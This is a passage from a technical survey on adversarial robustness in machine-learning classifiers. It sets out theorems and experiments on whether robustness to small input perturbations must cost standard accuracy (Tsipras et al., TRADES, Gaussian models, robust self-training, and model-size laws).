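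Gourdeau's results are harsher, because she requires every perturbed input to get its own true label. If the data can follow any distribution, no non-trivial set of rules can be learned robustly, even when the attacker can change only one bit of the input. Even on evenly distributed data, simple rules can need a huge number of examples. Suppose the correct label is "yes" only if 20 particular yes-or-no features are all present. About one random input in a million qualifies, so a training set much smaller than a million will probably contain only "no" examples, and the learner can't tell from them which features matter. But an attacker who can switch ten features can turn more than half of all inputs into a "yes". Gourdeau proves that for rules of this type, the number of examples needed grows at least exponentially with the number of features the attacker can switch. These rules can be learned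 from a reasonable number of examples when similar inputs have similar probabilities and the number of features the attacker can switch grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of features.

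## Arguments that robustness must cost standard accuracy

In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%, and networks with certified robustness usually lose more. Better methods or more data might recover some of this loss. But several theorems describe data for which some loss is unavoidable, because no single classifier has both the highest standard accuracy and the highest robust accuracy.

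### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove such a theorem for artificial data with two equally common labels, $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

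Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.04$. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.04y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time. Training for standard accuracy therefore favours the weak features.

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, or 0.08, can subtract $0.08y$ from every weak feature. This moves each feature's mean from $0.04y$ to $-0.04y$, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.003%. The same budget can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always $1$ or $-1$.

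To extend this to every classifier, let $A$ be the error rate on unmodified inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and $B$ the error rate on those whose strong feature does not. The standard error is $pA+(1-p)B$.

When an attacked input has label $+1$ and a strong feature of $+1$, its weak features point to $-1$, so the classifier can't distinguish it from an unmodified input with label $-1$ and a misleading strong feature. The classifier is therefore right about the attacked input with probability $B$, the probability that it is wrong about the unmodified one. By the same argument, its accuracy on attacked inputs with a misleading strong feature is $A$. Overall accuracy under this attack is therefore $pB+(1-p)A$.

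If standard accuracy is at least $1-e$, then $pA+(1-p)B\le e$. Since $p$ is at least one half,

$$pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[pA+(1-p)B\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under this one attack, so it obeys the same limit. With $p=0.95$, the fraction is 19:

| Standard accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
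| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. No classifier can have higher robust accuracy, because robust accuracy never exceeds standard accuracy. Relying on the weak features corrects the errors on the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is misleading, but it makes the other 95% vulnerable to attack.

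The limit depends only on the distribution, so more training data can't raise it. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the training objective determines which classifier a linear model learns. For these values, minimising the average standard loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the average adversarial loss gives 95% on both.

### Standard error and boundary error

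Robust error counts two kinds of input: those that the classifier gets wrong unmodified, and those that it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of a wrong answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share of the second kind the boundary error, so that

$$\text{robust error}=\text{standard error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

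Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has a standard error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%. The second figure is a lower bound because an attack stronger than PGD might find more failures.

The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply that lowering one error raises the other. To show that it can, Zhang and colleagues spread inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and alternate the labels on intervals of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels has no standard error. But every input is within $\varepsilon$ of an interval with the other label, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no boundary error, and its standard and robust errors are both 50%.

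TRADES, their training method, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network's predicted probabilities and $L$ is cross-entropy. The term with the maximum compares the predictions for the perturbed and original images without using the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. Minimizing it pushes the decision boundary away from the data whether or not the prediction is right. Adversarial training compares the prediction for the perturbed image with the label, which combines the two kinds of error in one number.

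TRADES searches for the perturbation with projected gradient steps. It starts from a slightly displaced copy of the image because the gradient of this comparison is zero at the image itself. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this form limits how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible standard error. The extension to more than two classes is heuristic.

The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of about 8/255, they measured:

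| β | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robustness by 18 points and lowered standard accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robustness by a further six points and lowered standard accuracy by about five more. This is a trade-off within one method and one architecture, and another method might do better on both measures.

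### Gaussian classes

For some simple distributions, the best classifier of any kind has an exact formula. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study the same two Gaussian classes as Robey and colleagues' theorem on probabilistic robustness, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A share $\pi$ of inputs is positive, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$. The classifier with the highest robust accuracy predicts "positive" when

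$$\frac{x\cdot\mu}{\|\mu\|_2}\;>\;\frac{1}{2(\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the classifier with the highest standard accuracy. The attacker in effect moves each centre a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the other. The input is then weaker evidence of its class, so the robust classifier relies more on which class is more common.

The logarithm is zero when the classes are equally common, so robustness then costs no standard accuracy. Otherwise no classifier is best at both measures. For an example that Dobriban and colleagues plot, with $\|\mu\|_2=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 20% positives, the formulas give these accuracies:

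| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best for standard accuracy | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| Best for robust accuracy | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Always "negative" | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The gain comes with more errors on the rarer class. The most robust classifier misses 65% of unmodified positives, compared with 38% for the most accurate one.

Using a large neural network doesn't avoid this trade-off. An attack expands a classifier's error region by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. Among all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded this way. Dobriban and colleagues use this fact to prove that for any classifier, some linear classifier has standard and robust accuracy at least as high.

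Equal class sizes no longer prevent a trade-off once there is a third class. Suppose three equally common classes have centres at −1, 0 and 1, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. The best standard classifier puts its boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, and has 58.9% standard and 38.6% robust accuracy. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has 56.1% standard and 48.4% robust accuracy. Including the middle region makes both neighbouring classes easier to attack, and only the few inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 are far enough inside it to be safe. Dobriban and colleagues show that, as conditions change, the most robust classifier of this type abruptly stops predicting the middle class, because no input in a region narrower than $2\varepsilon$ is safe from attack.

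The cost in standard accuracy also depends on the norm. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the most robust linear classifier for two classes shrinks each feature's mean toward zero by $\varepsilon$ and ignores features whose mean is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose that two equally common classes differ in one feature with a mean of 1 and 100 features with a mean of 0.1, where each mean changes sign with the label. With a budget of 0.1, the robust classifier ignores all 100 small features. It has 84.1% standard and 81.6% robust accuracy, while the best standard classifier has 92.1% standard and 73.8% robust accuracy. This is the same conflict between strong and weak features, but here the strong feature isn't misleading.

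### Linear regression

A trade-off also appears when a model predicts a number. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume that the target is $x\cdot\theta_0$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and that the features are independent standard Gaussians. A model with weights $\theta$ has an average squared error of

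$$s^2=\sigma_0^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2.$$

An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget can increase the absolute error on any input by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$. The average squared error under attack is therefore

$$s^2+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_2\,s.$$

The true weights $\theta_0$ minimise the standard error, but an attack changes the prediction less when the weights are smaller. Every best compromise between standard error and error under attack has the form $\theta_0/(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ grows with the emphasis on robustness. If $\|\theta_0\|_2$ and $\sigma_0$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, shrinking the weights by 10% raises the standard error by 1% and lowers the error under attack by about 6%. The weights with the lowest error under attack are about half the true ones, and they raise the standard error by 23%.

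The conflict exists for any positive budget, even with unlimited data, though Javanmard and colleagues find that with few examples per weight, adversarial training can lower the standard error. But the result doesn't carry over to classification accuracy, because halving all the weights changes no prediction when the sign of $x\cdot\theta$ determines the label.

### A transformer with unlimited data

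A theorem in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) extends the Gaussian results to linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models. The transformer learns each new two-class task from labelled, unmodified examples in its input, without changing its weights. It must then classify one more input, which an attacker may have changed.

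In every task the two classes are equally common Gaussians with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, and each task rotates the whole arrangement at random. The most accurate classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the most robust one has weights proportional to $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the budget. If the features are uncorrelated, the weight on feature $i$ changes from

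$$\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2+\tau}.$$

When all the variances $\sigma_i^2$ are equal, this divides every weight by the same factor and changes no prediction. When they differ, it shifts weight away from features with low variance. For example, let one feature have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second is more reliable, but an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 can reverse it. The two classifiers compare as follows:

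| Classifier | Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 and 30 | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| Most robust | 0.60 and 0.44 | 88.8% | 72.5% |

Kumano defines $r$ as the number of different variances among the directions in which the class centre has a component. By the theorem, an adversarially trained transformer's standard error exceeds the lowest possible by a fixed positive amount whenever $\varepsilon>0$ and $r\ge2$. This excess doesn't shrink even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task. If $r=1$, the excess is zero.

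The theorem requires a budget smaller than the length of $\mu$, at least $r$ layers and a smooth convex loss such as the logistic loss. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible average adversarial loss. Earlier researchers had worked out the optimal classifier for such data, so the trade-off comes from the Gaussian data. Kumano proves that adversarial training leads the transformer to that classifier on tasks it has never seen, and that it therefore loses the same amount of standard accuracy.

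Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, which could be chance, since the five runs had a standard deviation of nearly four points. These networks were trained on limited data and don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the results can't show whether the loss would persist with unlimited data.

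### Perturbations that change the true label

A different conflict arises when the budget is large enough to change what an input shows, for example by turning a handwritten 3 into an 8. The per-example constraint for the 3 then requires the classifier to label the 8 as a 3. If that 8 can also occur as an unmodified input, no classifier can satisfy the constraints on both. Tramèr and colleagues studied this problem in 2020 as a trade-off between invariance and sensitivity, since a classifier that ignores all small changes also ignores those that change the correct label.

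In Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating intervals, moving an input by $\varepsilon$ takes it into an interval where the other label is correct, so a classifier that gives the true label everywhere has 100% robust error.

In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack makes the weak features such strong evidence for the other class that an observer who knew the distribution would almost always choose the other label. If the classifier chooses it too, that counts as an error only because robustness is defined by the original label. Keeping the original label seems right for photographs with perturbations of at most 8/255, because a person still sees the same object.

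At larger budgets, the per-example constraint may be infeasible. Tsipras and colleagues write that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 32/255 on CIFAR-10, or 0.3 on MNIST's scale from 0 to 1, could change an image's true class, and that training against such strong attackers would be impossible. Yet their own MNIST network, trained at 0.3, had 97.37% standard accuracy and 89.92% accuracy under attack. Average accuracy can remain high when only some images can change class, even though a single conflicting pair makes the per-example constraint infeasible.

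### Whether natural images meet the assumptions

The limit of Tsipras and colleagues depends on an attacker strong enough to reverse the weak features. If those features had a mean of 0.08 and the attacker's budget were 0.04, their average would still give the right label 99.997% of the time under attack, and the trade-off would disappear. It would also disappear if the strong feature were always right. More generally, full robustness in this model lowers standard accuracy by at most $1-p$.

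For photographs, the features that survive an attack are presumably the ones people can see. People recognise objects very well despite changes of 8/255, which suggests that $p$ is close to 1 and the unavoidable loss of standard accuracy is small. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps because they use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists, today's networks may rely on such patterns and lose accuracy when robust training removes them. This second reply could explain why current methods lose accuracy, but it no longer supports the claim that every method must.

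The paper's best evidence for the mechanism comes from linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The classifier trained normally used even pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. How much standard accuracy the robust classifier loses is unclear, because the paper reports that its test accuracy is 74.65% under attack and 70.05% without one, which is impossible.

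The model also predicts that adversarial training leaves no boundary error, but Mądry and colleagues' deep network had a large one. Fragile features might account for the eight points of standard accuracy that this network lost, but not for its boundary error. Adversarial training also does not lower standard accuracy on every dataset. On MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, Tsipras and colleagues used it to raise accuracy under attack from 29.45% to 95.05%, and standard accuracy was 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for ordinary training.

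The Gaussian theorems assume that the classes overlap, so some errors are unavoidable even without an attacker. Photographs of cats and trucks may not overlap at all. Kumano's theorem requires that features differ in variance. This condition is much easier to meet, and pixels surely meet it, but the theorem also requires Gaussian distributions.

### Averages and the per-example constraint

All these theorems compare averages over examples. A classifier that met the per-example constraint on every possible input would make no ordinary errors, so standard accuracy can conflict with the constraint only when no classifier can satisfy it. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, for instance, no classifier exceeds 95% robust accuracy, so none satisfies the constraint across the distribution. A developer faces the choice between 95% on both measures and 99% on one of them only after accepting an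 average in place of the constraint.

A classifier can satisfy the constraint on a finite training set without losing standard accuracy. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost certainly differ in some feature by far more than twice the budget, so their perturbation sets don't overlap. A classifier can therefore return the training label for any input within the budget of a training example, and otherwise use the sign of the average weak feature. It satisfies the constraint on every training example and has 99.997% accuracy on new inputs, but under attack its accuracy on them is 0.003%. A real network can't isolate its training examples this precisely, so enforcing the constraint on them will probably change its answers on other inputs, but none of these theorems determines by how much.

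## Arguments that the cost comes from data, training or definitions

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network can classify every training image correctly, even under a PGD attack. Robustness seems to reduce accuracy only on new images, so the cause may be too little data or a flaw in the training method rather than a conflict between robustness and standard accuracy.

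### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two equally common Gaussian classes with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of $+1$ or $-1$ in the positive class and the opposite mean in the negative class. The noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget can then lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, typical results are:

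| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 0.002% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 29% |
| 9 | Almost 100% | 99% |

With one training example, most of each weight is noise. On an ordinary input, the noise largely cancels across the 10,000 features, but an attacker shifts every feature against the sign of its weight, so the noise adds up.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can avoid this. They set the noise so that one example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. A learner then needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples for 99% robust accuracy, where $d$ is the number of features. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, its expected robust accuracy is at most slightly above 50%. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of the centre is so close to zero in each feature that the attacker can subtract it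 from the input. Given the training data, the resulting input is equally likely to come from either class.

The extra data requirement depends on the distribution. If every feature is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier can undo any perturbation smaller than 1 by rounding each perturbed feature to the nearer value, so one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness there, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

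These results explain low robust accuracy better than they explain the drop in standard accuracy. In the Gaussian example, the same weights work well for both standard and robust accuracy, and collecting more data for robustness never lowers standard accuracy.

### Unlabelled data

The extra examples may not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) note that robustness mainly requires predictions to stay the same near each input, which a developer can train for without knowing the correct label. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps.

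1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a robust classifier on both sets.

In the example with 10,000 features, a classifier trained on one labelled input would label new inputs almost perfectly, so eight unlabelled inputs could replace the other eight labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues prove that this substitution works in general for the Gaussian model. It requires only as many labels as ordinary learning, and a total number of inputs within a constant factor of what fully labelled robust learning requires. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reach similar conclusions.

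SVHN allows a direct test, because it comes with about 531,000 extra labelled images whose labels the researchers could hide. These are the results for a budget of 4/255:

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Nearly all the gain in robustness came from the added images rather than their labels. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick 500,000 suitable images from a much larger collection. The first 100,000 gave about half the improvement, which suggests diminishing returns. Robustness still improved when only half the added images were relevant.

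### How correct information can raise standard error

A 2019 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues addresses standard accuracy directly. The task is to predict a number, and the true function rounds the input to the nearest whole number. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, so a straight line fits them exactly. The rest lie a small distance $\varepsilon$ to either side of a whole number and round to it, so the true function is perfectly robust.

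With few examples, ordinary training fits the line, which is slightly wrong on the rare inputs but good everywhere else. Adversarial training also has to fit the flat steps around each training point, so its curve is more complex and can be far off where there are no training points. With more examples, the gap in error shrinks, and eventually adversarial training gives the lower error. The training problem is convex, so poor optimisation can't be the cause of the gap.

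*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains the loss of standard accuracy with linear regression. Suppose a model has three weights, and its only training example determines only the third. Training picks the weights that fit with the smallest sum of squares, so it sets the first two to zero. Their true values are 1 and 0. Adding the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct target, 1, changes both to ½, so the second weight, which was right, is now wrong. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.5.

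The extra example was correct, but the preference for small weights made the model fit it partly by using the wrong feature. More examples would eventually determine all three weights and remove the error.

Robust self-training avoids the problem by staying close to the ordinary solution $\theta_{\text{std}}$ in its predictions. In linear regression, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_x\big[(x\cdot\theta-x\cdot\theta_{\text{std}})^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i\cdot\theta=y_i\;\text{ for every } i,\qquad x'\cdot\theta=x\cdot\theta\;\text{ for every allowed perturbation } x' \text{ of every } x.$$

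Both requirements are hard constraints, and only the distance from the ordinary solution is averaged. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the resulting solution's standard error is no higher than the ordinary solution's, and that its robust error equals its standard error. In the three-weight example, staying close to the ordinary predictions while fitting the extra point gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and an error of only 0.1. The proof assumes noiseless targets, perturbations that never change the target, and unlimited unlabelled data.

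On CIFAR-10 the method reduces the cost but doesn't remove it. The table compares networks of the same architecture at a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Extra unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
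| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Without extra images, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points. With extra images, the fair comparison is between robust and ordinary self-training, and the robust version's standard accuracy is 4.6 points lower. For rotated and shifted images, training for robustness did not lower standard accuracy even without extra images, and robust self-training raised it from 94.6% to 95.8%.

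The best evidence that limited data causes the drop in standard accuracy is that the drop on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the number of labelled training images grows. Raghunathan and colleagues infer that it should disappear with unlimited data, but they are extrapolating from at most 50,000 images.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. If this distance is always more than $2\varepsilon$, the perturbation sets of differently labelled images don't overlap. The table gives the smallest distances, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

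| Dataset | Twice the budget, 2ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of images with different labels differs by 54 of the 255 brightness levels in some colour value, while attacks moving both images towards each other could close a gap of only 16 levels. These figures exclude a few bad examples, including one SVHN image that appears with more than one label, which makes the per-example constraint infeasible on the full training set.

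Yang and colleagues then prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes themselves are this far apart. The classifier picks the class that contains the nearest possible image:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_k\;\operatorname{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(k)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal X^{(k)}$ is the set of all images of class $k$. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and more than $2\varepsilon$ from every other. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ leaves it within $\varepsilon$ of its own class and more than $\varepsilon$ from the rest, so the label doesn't change. This classifier satisfies the per-example constraint on every image that can occur.

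A developer has only a few thousand cat images, not the full set, so the training image nearest to a new cat image may well show a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances in a finite dataset don't prove that the underlying classes are separate.

The test is also very easy to pass in high dimensions. Even in the data of Tsipras and colleagues, where robustness provably reduces standard accuracy, the closest pair with different labels among 50,000 examples would typically be separated by about 50 times the attacker's budget. Wide separation between examples therefore does not rule out an unavoidable trade-off. People's ability to recognise slightly altered photographs is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists.

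Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to training methods that generalise poorly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of unmodified training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, and its accuracy under attack fell by 50 points between the two sets. On SVHN, combining TRADES with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, dropout made adversarial training slightly less robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to poor generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

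Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a two-class problem that a simple linear classifier solves accurately but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as most standard methods do, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of features. The robust pattern lies in a few random directions of otherwise Gaussian data. Nothing shows that photographs have this structure, but the result does show that the existence of a robust classifier and enough data to identify it don't guarantee that it can be learned in practice.

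### Whether constant predictions are the wrong goal

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the cost in standard accuracy to the usual robust loss. This loss compares the prediction for a perturbed image with the label probabilities of the original image, which trains the network to give the same probabilities throughout the perturbation set. The true probabilities may change within that set, even if the most likely label doesn't.

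Suppose a blurry photograph shows a cat with probability 0.9, and a perturbed version shows a cat with probability 0.6. A network that reports both probabilities correctly is as accurate as possible. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, is 0.23 between these two, so the usual loss penalises the network for being right. Pang and colleagues instead compare the prediction with the true probabilities $p$ at the perturbed image:

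$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'\in x+\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)\Big].$$

"Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition" proposes the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which compares a model's prediction at each perturbed input with the true label probabilities at that same input. A model that predicts the true probabilities has zero error, so with unlimited data the most accurate predictor is also the most robust by this measure.

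Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so training can't minimise SCORE directly. If a distance $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality replaces the divergence, then

$$\text{SCORE}_D\;\le\;\text{usual robust loss}_D+C,$$

where $C$ measures how much the true probabilities vary within the perturbation sets. Since $C$ doesn't depend on the network, lowering the usual loss with such a distance also lowers a bound on SCORE. Pushing the usual loss below $C$ makes the predictions too smooth, which Pang and colleagues offer as an explanation for robust overfitting. Plain distances trained poorly, so they used squared error, which a related bound covers.

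In a CIFAR-10 test with TRADES and a small network, squared error with a cap on each loss value raised standard accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack (49.14% to 49.57%). With adversarial training instead of TRADES, standard accuracy rose by only 0.3 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2. On a larger network trained with a million generated images, lowering the TRADES weight $\beta$ from 6 to 3 raised standard accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% with almost no change in robustness. These gains are too small to suggest that the definition accounts for most of the cost.

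The redefinition also leaves robust accuracy unchanged. Pang and colleagues assume that all images in a perturbation set have the same most likely label, so errors can be counted against the label of either the original or the perturbed image. Their objection therefore applies to the surrogate loss, not to the per-example constraint, which concerns only the predicted label. They also accept that a trade-off can remain when training data are limited.

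Requiring a constant label becomes absurd if the requirement applies around every conceivable input. A series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and if no single change may alter the label, both pictures must have the same one. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) warns that local constancy can become global constancy in this way. The constraint avoids this only if it is limited to images that actually occur and leaves gaps between the classes where the label may change.

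### Model size

A network might also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting data smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters as merely fitting them. For $n$ examples with noisy labels and a model with $p$ parameters, the Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies, apart from constants and logarithms,

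$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. Such a function matches $n$ noisy labels with probability only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ different functions, so one of them will probably match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. By this formula, a network with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, and only a network about 100 times larger could have a constant as low as 1. The law gives only a necessary condition, so a large network isn't guaranteed to be smooth.

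*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without the assumption about the distribution, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. The general lower bound on $L$ is then of order $n^{1/d}$, which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so the bound is almost uninformative for images.

Smoothness on the training data also doesn't ensure robustness on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* takes up for squared loss. If the targets have noise variance $\sigma^2$, no predictor can have a robust test loss below $\sigma^2$. A smooth function with training loss $\hat R$ has a robust training loss of at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon)^2$. The gap between the two is therefore at least

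$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.04$ and $L\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.16. A model that fits noise smoothly looks robust in training but cannot be robust on new data. The bound on $L$ is still of order $n^{1/d}$ when the analysis covers all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, and it also depends on the perturbation budget when the analysis covers only functions with a low robust loss. Neither version of the bound depends directly on the number of parameters. The paper has no experiments.

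Model size probably isn't the main obstacle on CIFAR-10, since existing networks can already fit every training image under attack.

### Fitting every training example

Fitting the training data exactly can itself reduce robustness. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, show this for linear regression with correct targets and more features than examples. Let $a$ be the error of the learned weights along the direction of the true weights, and let $b$ be the length of the part that points in other directions. The attacker can change the input only in those other directions, so the true target never changes. The standard error is $a^2+b^2$, and the robust error is

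$$a^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b^2+\sqrt{\tfrac8\pi}\;\varepsilon\, b\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

With twice as many features as examples and true weights of length 1, the smallest weights that fit the data have $a=b=0.5$. For $\varepsilon=0.4$, the standard error is 0.50 and the robust error is 0.77. If all the weights shrink by a quarter, the model no longer fits its training data. The standard error rises to 0.53, but the robust error falls to 0.73, because perturbing the input changes the prediction less when the weights are smaller.

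For classification, Donhauser and colleagues studied the linear classifier with the smallest weights that satisfy

$$y_i\,w\cdot(x_i+\delta)\ge 1\quad\text{for every }\delta\in\Delta\text{ and every } i.$$

This solution meets the per-example constraint on the training set, with a margin. In simulations with eight times as many features as examples and no wrong labels, classifiers kept from reaching it by either a penalty on large weights or early stopping had lower robust and standard error on new inputs.

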